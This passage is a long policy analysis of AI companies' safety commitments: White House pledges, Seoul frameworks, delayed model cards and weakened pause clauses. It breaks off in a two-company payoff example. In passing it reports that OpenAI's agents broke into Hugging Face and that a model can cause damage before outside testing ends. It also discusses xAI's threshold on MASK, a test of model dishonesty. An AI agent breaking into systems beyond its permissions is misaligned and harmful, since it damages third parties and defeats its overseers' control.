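| Sharing information | 4 | 53% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic documented private sharing with government |
| Protecting weights | 3 | 17% | 11 companies scored zero |
| Reports from outsiders | 2 | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
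| Marking AI content | 4 | 92% | Eight companies got full marks because they made no audio or image models |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% | All 16 reported capabilities, but only five reported safety evaluations |
| Research on social risks | 4 | 55% | Only Google and Inflection showed that they empowered their trust and safety teams |
| Society's challenges | 3 | 35% | No company got the mark for helping citizens understand AI |

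The 92% for marking AI content is misleadingly high. The eight companies that made audio or image models averaged 84%, which is still the best result for any commitment. Apple, one of the eight, scored zero.

Weight security has the lowest average score, at 17% across 16 companies, but that average doesn't describe a typical company. Eleven scored zero because they documented nothing that counted. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each got two marks out of three, while Amazon and Google each got one. On average, these five documented about half of what they had promised (53%).

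The published paper's results section also gives 22.9% for weight security. The figures differ because the longer version gives Palantir all three marks by default, as it isn't known to develop frontier models, whereas Palantir is counted as zero in the 17% figure. Leaving Palantir out gives 18%, so the main finding holds either way.

Default marks, which gave companies credit for promises that didn't apply to them, have a larger effect on the overall average. Without the marks for Palantir's weights and for audio and image models that companies didn't make, the average falls from just over half to just under 50%.

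### What a mark establishes

Companies earned marks for describing what they did, whether or not they did it well. OpenAI received full marks for testing. Yet Transformer cites a whistleblower who told The Washington Post that OpenAI had rushed GPT-4o through internal testing in one week and planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe. Wang and colleagues excluded press reports, so this account could not affect OpenAI's score.

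Two assessments also conflict on whether OpenAI's reward programme for reporting flaws covered its models. Transformer reported in 2024 that the programme excluded models. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI credit for including them, citing an OpenAI document from 2023. OpenAI may have changed the programme during 2024, but a 2023 document wouldn't show that.

The researchers were deliberately generous where a commitment's wording was vague. They gave Meta credit for protecting children because it works with two child protection organisations, although Wang and colleagues note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. They were stricter when a company's evidence didn't match the promise. Meta claimed to fulfil the information-sharing commitment by publishing material about its models, but the researchers counted only sharing that went beyond publication.

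The scores also cannot show that the promises changed anything. Every company reported its models' capabilities, but each had good commercial reasons to do so anyway. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first signatories scored higher because their existing business practices fitted the commitments better. The Benton Institute's *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What’s changed?*, which summarises a review by MIT Technology Review, reports progress on testing and watermarks, "with big caveats". Measuring the promises' effect would require knowing what each company had planned to do before it signed.

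### Whether silence should count as failure

Wang and colleagues gave a zero both to companies whose documents fell short and to companies that published nothing. This choice affects the scores more than any other. Only the sixth commitment, on public reporting, required companies to publish what they did, so a company could keep the other seven and still score zero on them.

The objection is strongest for weight security, because a detailed account of how a company guards its weights could help someone steal them. Some companies may also lack permission to reveal what they have shared with a government. And the promise covers only "proprietary and unreleased" weights, so a company such as Meta, which was then releasing the weights of its main Llama models for anyone to download, had less to do to keep it.

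Wang and colleagues accept that a company that disclosed nothing may still have kept its commitments. But they argue that these were prominent public promises, and that companies which say they support transparency should expect people to judge them on what they disclose. A promise that nobody can verify provides no accountability. They also point out that each of the three weight security indicators had been met by at least one company. Anthropic, for instance, had disclosed a programme to detect insider threats, and OpenAI had described a system for controlling access to weights. Other companies could presumably have disclosed as much without helping anyone steal their weights.

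That last argument is convincing, because the indicators required so little. A company only had to indicate, perhaps in a single sentence, that it had a programme for catching disloyal employees, without explaining how it worked. Salesforce sells insider threat detection to its customers but got no mark, because it hadn't made clear that it used such a programme to protect its own AI systems.

But a zero doesn't show that the weights are unprotected. Inflection scored zero on weight security. In January 2025, two weeks after the cut-off, it told the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, that it encrypts its weights and lets only authorised staff with additional background checks handle them. If Wang and colleagues had accepted that as evidence for two of the three indicators, Inflection's overall score would have risen from 37% to 43%, and the average for weight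 security from 17% to 21%, even if Inflection's security had stayed the same.

Counting silence as failure makes sense when judging whether the commitments let the public hold companies to account, since outsiders can't tell a secret success from a secret failure. But when judging whether the companies' weights are safe, unproven indicators should be recorded as unknown. Excluding Palantir, Wang and colleagues found enough evidence to award eight of 45 marks for weight security. The other 37 mostly reflect how little outsiders know.

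The public reporting commitment avoids this difficulty and provides the clearest evidence in the study, because a company that promised to publish something and didn't has broken its promise. All 16 companies described what their flagship models could do, and 15 listed inappropriate uses. Only five published safety evaluations, only five published red-teaming results, and only Anthropic and OpenAI published both. The commitment lets companies withhold tests of dangerous capabilities when publishing them would be irresponsible, so some of the gaps may be legitimate. But it has no such exception for a model's limitations, and OpenAI, the highest scorer, did not get credit for reporting them because its o1 system card covered safety problems without describing the model's limitations comprehensively.

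An auditor could resolve much of the conflict between secrecy and accountability by inspecting a company's security in private and publishing only whether it met a standard. Wang and colleagues make a more modest recommendation. They want precise promises suited to each company's business, and a public report, perhaps six months after signing, on what the company has done about each promise.

### What the companies told the Brennan Center

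In December 2024 the Brennan Center wrote to companies that had signed the White House commitments, a separate agreement on elections, or both. It asked what they had done about each promise and said it would publish an analysis. *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (February 2025) rates the companies only on the election agreement, but their replies also contain evidence about the White House commitments.

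Amazon's reply (Schrantz, 2025) described extensive internal testing of its Nova models and work with other companies on methods of testing for weapons risks and deception. Its long discussion of security was almost entirely about customers' data. It didn't mention protecting model weights, which Amazon had promised to do.

In its reply, Google addressed each of the eight commitments. On model weights, it wrote that it develops, trains and stores its models on its own infrastructure, where central security teams apply the company's AI security framework. On sharing information with governments and companies, it listed contributions to a research programme, a safety benchmark and the promises it had made in Seoul. Most of these don't involve telling anyone about a newly discovered danger.

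In its reply, Inflection was the most candid about what was missing. Eighteen months after promising tests by independent experts, the company was still "exploring ways" to involve them in evaluating its models. It had no formal watermarking system, though Wang and colleagues gave it full marks for that commitment because it made no audio or image models. It also "planned" to publish regular reports on its systems, which it had already committed to do.

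None of these replies came with proof. The Brennan Center had the same problem with the election agreement, which 27 companies signed in February 2024. They promised, among other things, to detect and label deceptive AI content about elections. The companies had three chances to report their progress: a letter from Senator Mark Warner, the agreement's own website and the Brennan Center's request. About 85% gave Warner some information, but fewer than half contributed to the website, and only 12 answered the Brennan Center.

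In *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), the Brennan Center rated each commitment as met, partly met, or "not met or no information provided", and took what the companies wrote as true. Companies that hadn't submitted a report received 65.5% of the lowest ratings. The rest were for commitments that companies left out of their reports. Anthropic, for instance, told Warner about seven of its eight commitments but not the one on educating the public, so it got the lowest rating for that one.

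Like Wang and colleagues, the Brennan Center grouped companies that disclosed nothing about a promise with companies that failed to keep it, though its label makes this clear. It handled irrelevant promises better, marking Arm, which designs computer processors, "not applicable" for policies on deceptive content instead of giving it automatic credit.

The Brennan Center's ratings also depended on how specifically a company described its work. On the agreement's website, Google mentioned support for media literacy in general terms and was rated "partly met" for public education. In its letter to Warner, Google gave specifics, including €25 million for media literacy, and was rated "met". The Brennan Center used the better of the two in its overall ratings. It concluded that future agreements should include independent audits, paid for from a common fund so that no company hires its own auditor.

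### After the change of administration

After President Trump returned to office in January 2025, his administration rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI. The commitments were the companies' own promises, and Wang and colleagues note that nobody undid them. But much of the pressure to keep them disappeared. The Biden White House had said it would continue to remind the companies of their responsibilities, though it had never set up a way to monitor what they did.

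Shortly before Trump took office, FedScoop asked all 16 companies whether they would stick to the commitments. Inflection and Scale AI said they would, and Nvidia said its position hadn't changed. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. OpenAI, Amazon, IBM and Salesforce sent general statements about working with the government or developing AI responsibly. FedScoop reported no answer from the other seven. Few companies were willing to reaffirm the commitments publicly, but this is weak evidence that any planned to drop them, since a company may have had political reasons to avoid praising a Biden policy.

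Anthropic then removed several of the 2023 commitments from its website, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its website*, which cites The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies. The removed commitments included promises to share information about risks and to research bias. On 6 March 2025, People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* reported that Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, had said the company still intended to honour its commitments.

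Removing a promise from a website makes the promise harder to enforce through public pressure, which was the only enforcement available, though it doesn't break the promise. Wang and colleagues had singled out Anthropic for praise because it published a page matching its commitments to its actions. Anthropic still maintains such a page, but in the version of 23 July 2026, the sections on risk assessment, cybersecurity and public reporting connect the company's practices to later international pledges, including those made in Seoul, and not to the White House commitments on the same subjects.

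No one appears to have scored the 16 companies again using evidence from after 2024. The different averages people cite come from versions of the same study, not from repeated measurements. Other organisations have since graded AI companies on their safety frameworks and wider practices, but they used different criteria, so their grades can't show whether a company has become better or worse at keeping these eight promises.

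A new assessment would probably produce different scores. Companies now publish much more about their most capable models, including risk reports that didn't exist in 2024, and some of that would earn marks under the same rules. The flagship models have also changed, as have at least one company's products. Anthropic got full marks for watermarking partly because it made no audio models. Its page now lists voice output among Claude's features, so under the 2024 rules it would need evidence to earn the marks it once got automatically. On that page, the company says only that it has explored watermarking and is preparing to comply with the law.

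## The 2024 Seoul commitments and how far they were kept

The promises AI companies made in Seoul in 2024 are easier to check than the White House ones. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework by a set date and to explain there when it would refuse to build or release a model.

Sixteen companies signed the Seoul commitments on 21 May 2024, the first day of a summit hosted by Britain and South Korea. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists nine American companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI), Cohere from Canada, Mistral from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu from China. Their deadline was the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Nvidia, the American start-up Magic and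 the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI also signed just before that summit, according to MLex (2025).

### What the companies agreed

*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024) commits each company to defining thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless the company reduced them. The company must explain how it chose the thresholds, give examples of situations that would cross them, and set out how it will keep risks below them. If it can't keep risks below the thresholds, it promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

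The companies also promised to be open about how they carry out these commitments and to explain how, "if at all", governments and other outsiders take part in assessing their models. They may withhold information that would increase risk if published, or commercial secrets whose disclosure would do more harm than good. They should still share more detail privately with trusted bodies such as their home governments.

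One paragraph of the Seoul commitments repeats all eight White House commitments in similar words, so companies that had not made them to the White House, including xAI, Mistral and Samsung, made them in Seoul.

The wording of the commitments makes a breach hard to prove. They apply only to frontier models, meaning those that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced ones, and in practice each company decides whether its model qualifies. They set no deadline for reporting on a new model. Companies may also change their approach if they publish the change and their reasons.

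Other terms are stricter. The promise not to build or release a dangerous model has no exception for companies whose rivals are less careful. It must also be possible to test whether a model has crossed a threshold.

The Seoul commitments did not make anyone responsible for checking whether companies kept them. Yoshua Bengio welcomed the commitments in the British government's announcement but said they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures".

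### Who published a framework

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* tracks which signatories have published a framework for severe risks:

| Outcome | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Published before the Seoul summit | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI |
| Published after it | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia |
| Published a draft in February 2025 and a final version in August | xAI |
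| Published something narrower | IBM (a summary of its existing practices), Samsung (a framework for AI on its devices) |
| Published no framework | 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

Twelve of the 20 signatories (60%) have published a framework, including ten of the original 16. The commitments could have prompted at most nine of these, since three companies already had one. They probably had some effect, because Meta's first framework and xAI's draft both appeared within days of the deadline.

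Some of the smaller developers could plausibly argue that they had nothing to report because they had no frontier model. But they chose to sign, and METR has written an example framework for companies below the frontier. Inflection had also given the impression that it would publish a framework. Referring to the Paris summit, its co-founder Reid Hoffman wrote in the British announcement, "We look forward to discussing our safety framework".

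The argument is weaker for Mistral, which has continued to compete with the leading developers. In May 2026 it was developing a model for banks without access to Anthropic's Mythos, according to The Star's *Mistral developing new AI model for banks lacking Mythos access* (2026). It wasn't clear how the new model would compare with Mythos, but Mistral was likely to pitch it as a lower-risk, homegrown alternative.

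The signatories also promised that their frameworks would include risk thresholds and a commitment to stop both development and release if they couldn't keep risks below them. In METR's December 2025 record of which frameworks contained these elements, only six had all three (those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft). Amazon's and xAI's had no conditions for halting development, and Magic's had none for halting release. By this stricter measure, 30% of the signatories had produced what they promised. Even this figure overstates how far the commitments were kept, because Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened their promises to pause.

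The Midas Project (2025) had earlier reached a similar conclusion, reporting nine days after the Paris summit began that most of the original 16 companies had not met every part of the promise. It named Meta and xAI as well as Mistral, so it was judging what the documents said and not only whether they existed.

The evidence for late 2026 is less complete. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which reviewed nine companies using evidence up to 3 June, found that Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) still had no published framework. The known changes since then are revisions to existing frameworks, such as xAI's of 30 June and Anthropic's of July. METR's count of twelve is therefore still the best available figure, though a smaller signatory could have published a framework since then without attracting notice.

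### xAI's missed deadline

xAI met the Paris deadline only with a draft. It set itself a new deadline of 10 May 2025 for the final version and missed that as well, as Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, reported. The final framework (xAI (2025)) is dated 20 August, more than six months after the Paris summit.

Unlike most frameworks, the final version of xAI's framework set a numerical threshold. To release a model, xAI required a dishonesty rate below 50% on MASK, a test of whether a model contradicts what it appears to believe. Anyone with the test could check whether a model had passed, which is what the Seoul text calls for. But a model that was dishonest 49% of the time would pass. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* objects that MASK has almost nothing to do with the kind of misalignment that could cause a catastrophe, and notes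 that xAI had not replied to its criticism.

### Grades for nine companies

The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index is the broadest recent attempt to judge how good the frameworks are. It covers nine companies. Seven signed the Seoul commitments, and the other two, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, signed a Chinese equivalent.

The institute's staff collected evidence on 37 indicators in six domains. Most of it came from public documents, and some came from a survey that five companies answered: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai. Seven outside experts then graded the domains they knew about, and each company's overall score is the average of its six domain scores. The scores use the American university grading scale, on which an A is worth 4.0 and a C is worth 2.0.

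| Company | Overall score | Overall grade | Grade for safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F |

The index gives OpenAI a C+ in its results section but a C in its scorecard. The C fits the grading scale, since OpenAI scored below the 2.3 needed for a C+. Of the eight companies also graded in the previous edition (December 2025), OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek received lower grades this time, and only Meta received a higher one.

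The framework grades cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it assigns responsibility for them. SaferAI, a non-profit that rates safety frameworks, devised these four indicators and supplied evidence but did no grading. The reviewers considered Anthropic's framework the most detailed. They found Meta's threat modelling strong but its treatment of chemical and biological risks inadequate. They thought some of xAI's thresholds were useful but noted that xAI had not said who could act on them.

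The reviewers also found that thresholds were rarely quantitative in any company's framework, which conflicts with the Seoul requirement that thresholds be testable.

Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have not published frameworks. They avoided an F in the frameworks domain partly because they have dedicated safety teams and have signed safety commitments, which one reviewer dismissed as "generic and used only as a reference". It is odd to give credit there for a signature, especially to Z.ai, which had signed a promise to publish a framework.

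### Whether an advocacy group can grade fairly

One objection is that the Future of Life Institute campaigns on the subject it is grading. It exists to reduce large-scale risks from technology, and in 2023 it organised an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Some of the reviewers are also campaigners. Sneha Revanur founded Encode, which advocates regulation of AI, and David Krueger founded Evitable. In a statement the institute published with the results, Krueger called the companies' lack of progress on credible safety plans "scandalous".

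The institute's views also affected what it measured. One indicator is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Another is whether it answered the institute's own survey. These are two of the ten indicators in one of the six domains, so with equal weights they would account for about 3% of the overall score. But reviewers could choose their own weights. The institute also keeps their individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell how much the reviewers disagreed or recalculate the results without a particular reviewer.

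This is a good reason to distrust the absolute grades. Whether the best company deserves a C+ or a B+ depends on what a reviewer considers adequate safety, and a panel worried about extinction will expect more than a panel that isn't. Small differences between grades are unreliable too. If all seven reviewers had graded every domain, one of them marking xAI 0.35 points higher in each would have raised its grade from an F to a D-.

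The broad ranking is more credible. A harsh panel lowers everyone's grade, so harshness alone can't explain a gap of more than two points between Anthropic and Mistral. Wang and colleagues, who scored the White House commitments by a different method, also put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at the top. But both assessments are limited by their reliance mainly on what companies publish. The institute had to assume that official reports were true, and it couldn't assess how well companies protect their model weights.

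The index also doesn't cover the events of summer 2026. Its reviewers received their evidence on 3 June, before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and before Anthropic disclosed its own cases.

### Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

A company can publish a good framework and still fail to follow it. The best-documented dispute over this began on 25 March 2025, when Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card. Google advertised that the model beat its rivals on standard tests by "meaningful margins", and within days made it available to all its free users.

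According to TIME, Google said at the time that this was an "experimental" release to collect feedback and that the company had already run safety tests. The first model card appeared 22 days after the release, with only a short section on safety. On 28 April, 34 days after the release, Google replaced it with a 17-page version that described specific tests. These showed "significant" though not yet dangerous improvements in areas such as hacking. The new version mentioned outside testers but didn't name them.

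In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI, published the letter. According to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025), the signatories demanded that Google treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, and name its outside testers and give the dates of their work.

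Google replied that it was "fulfilling our public commitments". It also answered a question it had avoided in the spring, telling TIME that the testers included the UK's AI Security Institute and three private groups, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. The institute had received the model only after Google released it.

PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* argues that Google violated the spirit of its promise to assess risks before release and explicitly violated its promise to explain how governments take part. The first charge is difficult to prove because Google said it had tested the model beforehand, and the Seoul text requires companies to consider outside evaluations only "as appropriate".

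The second charge is stronger. Google took five months to confirm that a government had tested the model, even though reporters had asked directly in April. But the commitment sets no time limit, and Google could argue that it requires a general account of how outsiders are involved, rather than a list of testers for each model.

The weakest part of Google's defence is its claim that the release was experimental. The Seoul text makes no exception for experiments, and calling a model experimental doesn't reduce its risk when anyone can use it. Google probably complied with the exact wording of the commitments, but for more than a month the public lacked the information the commitments were meant to provide.

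### Other releases without a report

Google's delay was not unusual. In the same article, Nolan describes the model card for Meta's Llama 4 as about as brief as Google's first one. Other companies released models with no report at all:

| Release | What was missing | The company's answer |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Deep Research, February 2025 | A safety report for the first 22 days | It had done "rigorous safety testing" |
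| OpenAI's GPT-4.1, 2025 | Any safety report | The model was "not a frontier model" |
| xAI's Grok 4, July 2025 | A system card at release | It had run internal evaluations |

People used Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes long reports, for three weeks before OpenAI published its assessment of it. The delay concerned a serious risk. METR quotes OpenAI's finding that, before safeguards, models like this one were "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats".

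OpenAI's answer on GPT-4.1 fits the Seoul definition fairly well, because its own reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, outperformed GPT-4.1 on many tests. But OpenAI made that judgement itself, and without a report, outsiders had less evidence with which to check it.

The same answer wouldn't work for GPT-5.4 Pro, which OpenAI released on 5 March 2026. *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that Pro was probably the best model for many tasks relevant to catastrophic risk, including biological research and cyberattacks. OpenAI published a system card only for the related GPT-5.4 Thinking. According to the post, OpenAI had not published separate cards for its Pro models since at least o3-pro, in 2025.

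The missing card doesn't prove that OpenAI ran no tests on Pro. If Pro is largely the Thinking model with more computing time, OpenAI could argue that one card covers both. That would be only a partial answer, because extra computing time can bring out abilities that a test of the Thinking model would miss.

xAI's answer on Grok 4 is the least informative. Nolan (2025) reported in July that the company had given no details of its evaluations. Accounts differ on when it corrected this. AI Lab Watch writes that xAI's first model card came out together with the final framework, which is dated 20 August, but TIME reported on 29 August that Grok 4 still had no safety report. TIME may have overlooked the card, or xAI may have posted the documents later than the date printed on them.

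OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control. In September 2026 The Midas Project accused it of not doing so for its latest releases, the Astra models. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that this could also be a breach of the law. This complaint is easier to settle than the one about Gemini because it concerns a particular document that OpenAI had said it would publish.

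None of these cases tests the most important promise, to hold back a model that a company can't make safe. The Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* records that OpenAI has at least once halted the roll-out of a new model over safety concerns. But a company that releases a model after adding safeguards may also be keeping the promise. To tell whether it is, outsiders would need to know how much risk remained and where the company had set its limit.

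### Access for government testers

Government testing could fill some of these gaps, because officials can see material that companies won't publish. But access has mostly depended on the companies' cooperation. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, leading developers agreed to let the British institute test models before release, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*. The Seoul text is weaker because it commits companies only to considering evaluations by their home governments where appropriate.

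Google's conduct shows how much discretion this leaves. Fortune (2025) reported that Google had given the British institute earlier Gemini models to evaluate, yet the institute received Gemini 2.5 Pro only after the public did. Testing after release can still find problems, but it can't prevent harm in the meantime or inform the decision to release. The case against Google is therefore stronger under the Bletchley agreement than under the Seoul text.

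In the United States, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements in August 2024 that gave the government's AI Safety Institute access to major new models before and after release. The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025 and moved its focus towards national security.

By 2026 the American government no longer relied only on invitations. The Star reported in May that Mythos had led the White House to consider an executive order to vet new models before release. The June directive on Fable 5 was a Commerce Department export-control order that suspended the model days after its public release, according to the Future of Life Institute. This order and the later limits on GPT-5.6 gave officials far more influence over releases than the Seoul commitments had, but didn't make the companies or the government more open about the results.

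Outside testing can also come too late even if it finishes before the public release. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outsiders had finished testing only after its staff had been using the model widely for some time. No other company disclosed this timing, so others may also let staff use models widely before outside testing ends. The break-in at Hugging Face shows that a model can do damage during this period.

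### Chinese companies' parallel promises

Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign in Seoul. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed a separate set of promises, which appear in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024). The signatories included Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei and Tencent, as well as the three companies that had signed or would soon sign the Seoul commitments.

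Singer concludes in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (2025) that the Seoul commitments probably inspired the Chinese ones directly, because the two texts are very similar and in places identical. In both texts, companies promise to try to break their own models before release, to describe what the models can and can't do, and to make particular people responsible for safety. The Chinese text goes further on protecting data and infrastructure, and it mentions safety measures for open-source models.

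But the Chinese signatories agreed only to define "realistic safety risk baselines", not to set thresholds for intolerable risk or to hold back a model that crosses one. They also set no deadline for publishing a framework, so DeepSeek and Alibaba haven't broken their commitment by having none. Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI also signed the Seoul text, so the missing deadline doesn't excuse them.

The Chinese promises may matter more than their wording suggests. A think tank under China's industry ministry announced them, and Singer points out that earlier pledges from the same industry alliance laid the groundwork for binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. But the Future of Life Institute's reviewers criticized companies that leave safety to the state, describing this strategy for controlling highly advanced systems as "complete passivity".

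### What Paris and New Delhi added

At the Seoul summit, twenty-seven countries also agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe risks, such as AI help with biological and chemical weapons, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Shared thresholds would have made it much harder for each company to choose one that suited it.

The Paris summit brought four new signatories to the Seoul commitments and prompted several companies to publish frameworks, but its main declaration was about inclusive and sustainable AI, and the United States and Britain declined to sign it. At the next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, leading developers made new voluntary commitments to share aggregated data on how people use AI and to test models in more languages. These aims were useful, but they did not address the eight signatories that had not published a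 framework for severe risks a year after the deadline.

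## Promises to pause development and how companies changed them

In a pause clause, a company promises to stop training a model, or delay its release, if its safeguards aren't good enough. Keeping this promise can cost a company more than keeping any other promise in a safety framework, because its rivals may keep selling while it waits. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all made such promises and have since weakened or dropped them. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute called this moving the goalposts.

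### The old and new wording

The earliest promises appear in the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023).

| Company | Earlier promise | Later position |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023: "we commit to pause the scaling" of models, or delay their release, whenever safety measures fall behind | February 2026: it recommends safeguards for the whole industry, but "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" |
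| OpenAI | December 2023: only models that score "high" risk or below after safeguards "can be developed further", and only those at "medium" or below "can be deployed" | April 2025: "we may adjust our requirements" if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | To pause, even alone, if its models approached set danger levels | Weakened or dropped by June 2026 |
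| Meta | To pause, even alone, if its models approached set danger levels | Weakened or dropped by June 2026 |

The evidence on Google DeepMind and Meta is more limited because it comes from the Future of Life Institute, which doesn't date the changes or compare the wording. The institute urges Google DeepMind to reverse its "backsliding on pause commitments" but makes no such recommendation to Meta.

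Anthropic wrote in its first policy that other companies' dangerous models would not make it acceptable for its own to be dangerous, and it promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. The policy allowed for looser rules in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after Anthropic had consulted governments. In October 2024, Anthropic still described the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

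By May 2025 the exception was much wider. Anthropic wrote that "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer passed or was about to pass a threshold without equivalent protection, and so posed a serious risk to the world. It reasoned that its own model would then add little risk. If it did so, it said it would acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act. The same version contained a promise to pause training if security fell short, so Anthropic had both a pause clause and a way to avoid pausing at least nine months before the 2026 rewrite.

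The rewrite of 24 February 2026 reversed the default. Anthropic had promised to pause unless an exception applied, whereas Anthropic's current policy commits it to delay in only two situations:

- **Anthropic is clearly ahead.** It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
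- **All its close competitors are careful.** It has strong evidence that every developer with such a model, or close to having one, can make that argument. It will delay until its own protections are at least as good.

Neither commitment applies if even one careless competitor is close behind. "Highly capable" refers to the threshold for automated research, so a model that crosses only a biology threshold isn't covered either. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it might pause in other circumstances. In the current text, it writes that it "would strongly consider" doing so, which leaves the decision to the company.

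The two commitments may already matter, since Anthropic told investors in November that it had met the research threshold. But Anthropic concedes that it will often know too little about its competitors to tell whether either situation exists.

OpenAI's framework, as revised in April 2025, allows the release of a model with "High" capabilities once safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. If a model reaches "Critical", OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. One change made the framework stricter by lowering the Critical threshold for hacking. The 2023 version required that a model be able to find and exploit flaws across all software projects, but under the new wording "many hardened real-world critical systems" are enough.

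Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause about rivals at the time. Under the clause's four conditions, OpenAI would, before changing its requirements, confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's. These conditions make the clause narrower than its critics sometimes suggest, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

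### Why companies say they can't stop alone

Anthropic argues that because the total danger depends on every developer, a company that pauses alone lets careless rivals set the pace and loses the influence that comes from doing safety research on the best models. An Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor. The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation.

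Some safeguards may also be beyond any one company. Anthropic cites RAND, which found that the highest of its five security levels is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. A company that promised to pause until it reached that level could be promising to pause indefinitely. Anthropic could have kept its old promise by defining the higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but it decided that this would defeat their purpose. Changing the promise openly was better, because outsiders could at least see how it had been weakened.

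Critics reply that a promise to pause is needed when pausing would put a company at a disadvantage. Frontier companies nearly always have a competitor close behind, so a promise that lapses under competition will rarely apply. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders think Anthropic broke its commitments, and asks why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic can't. Anthropic's first policy did allow the board to change it after consulting the trust, so the company had always reserved the right to revise its promise. But that right made the promise much less valuable to anyone relying on it.

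Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the Future of Life Institute's panel, says companies now plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". The written policies don't go that far. OpenAI's clause still requires safeguards, and Anthropic still plans protections for each of its thresholds.

Anthropic's own account of the old policy gives the critics better support. Anthropic says the policy pushed it to build stronger filters against chemical and biological weapons, because staff had to treat the filters as a requirement for launching new models. The new policy relies more on public goals that are "not hard commitments". When Anthropic rewrote the policy, it also acknowledged that the situation it was preparing for, in which one developer pauses while less careful ones move ahead, had "not yet arisen".

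### A two-company example

Which argument is right depends partly on whether a second dangerous model adds to the danger from the first. Suppose two companies each have a model with inadequate safeguards, and each must either pause or continue. To use invented numbers, a company gains 3 points by continuing. If each model adds its own danger, both companies lose 2 points for each one that continues. If one dangerous model is enough to do all the damage, both lose 4 points whether one company continues or both do.

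| | Each model adds danger | One dangerous model is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | A 0, B 0 | A 0, B 0 |
| Only A continues | A +1, B −2 | A −1, B −4 |
| Only B continues | A −2, B +1 | A −4, B −1 |
| Both continue | A −1, B −1 | A −1, B −1 |

The companies' argument holds when one dangerous model is enough to cause the harm. If B continues, pausing lowers A's score from −1 to −4 and leaves the danger unchanged. This can be true of models that help with weapons, because an attacker whom A turns away can use B's model.

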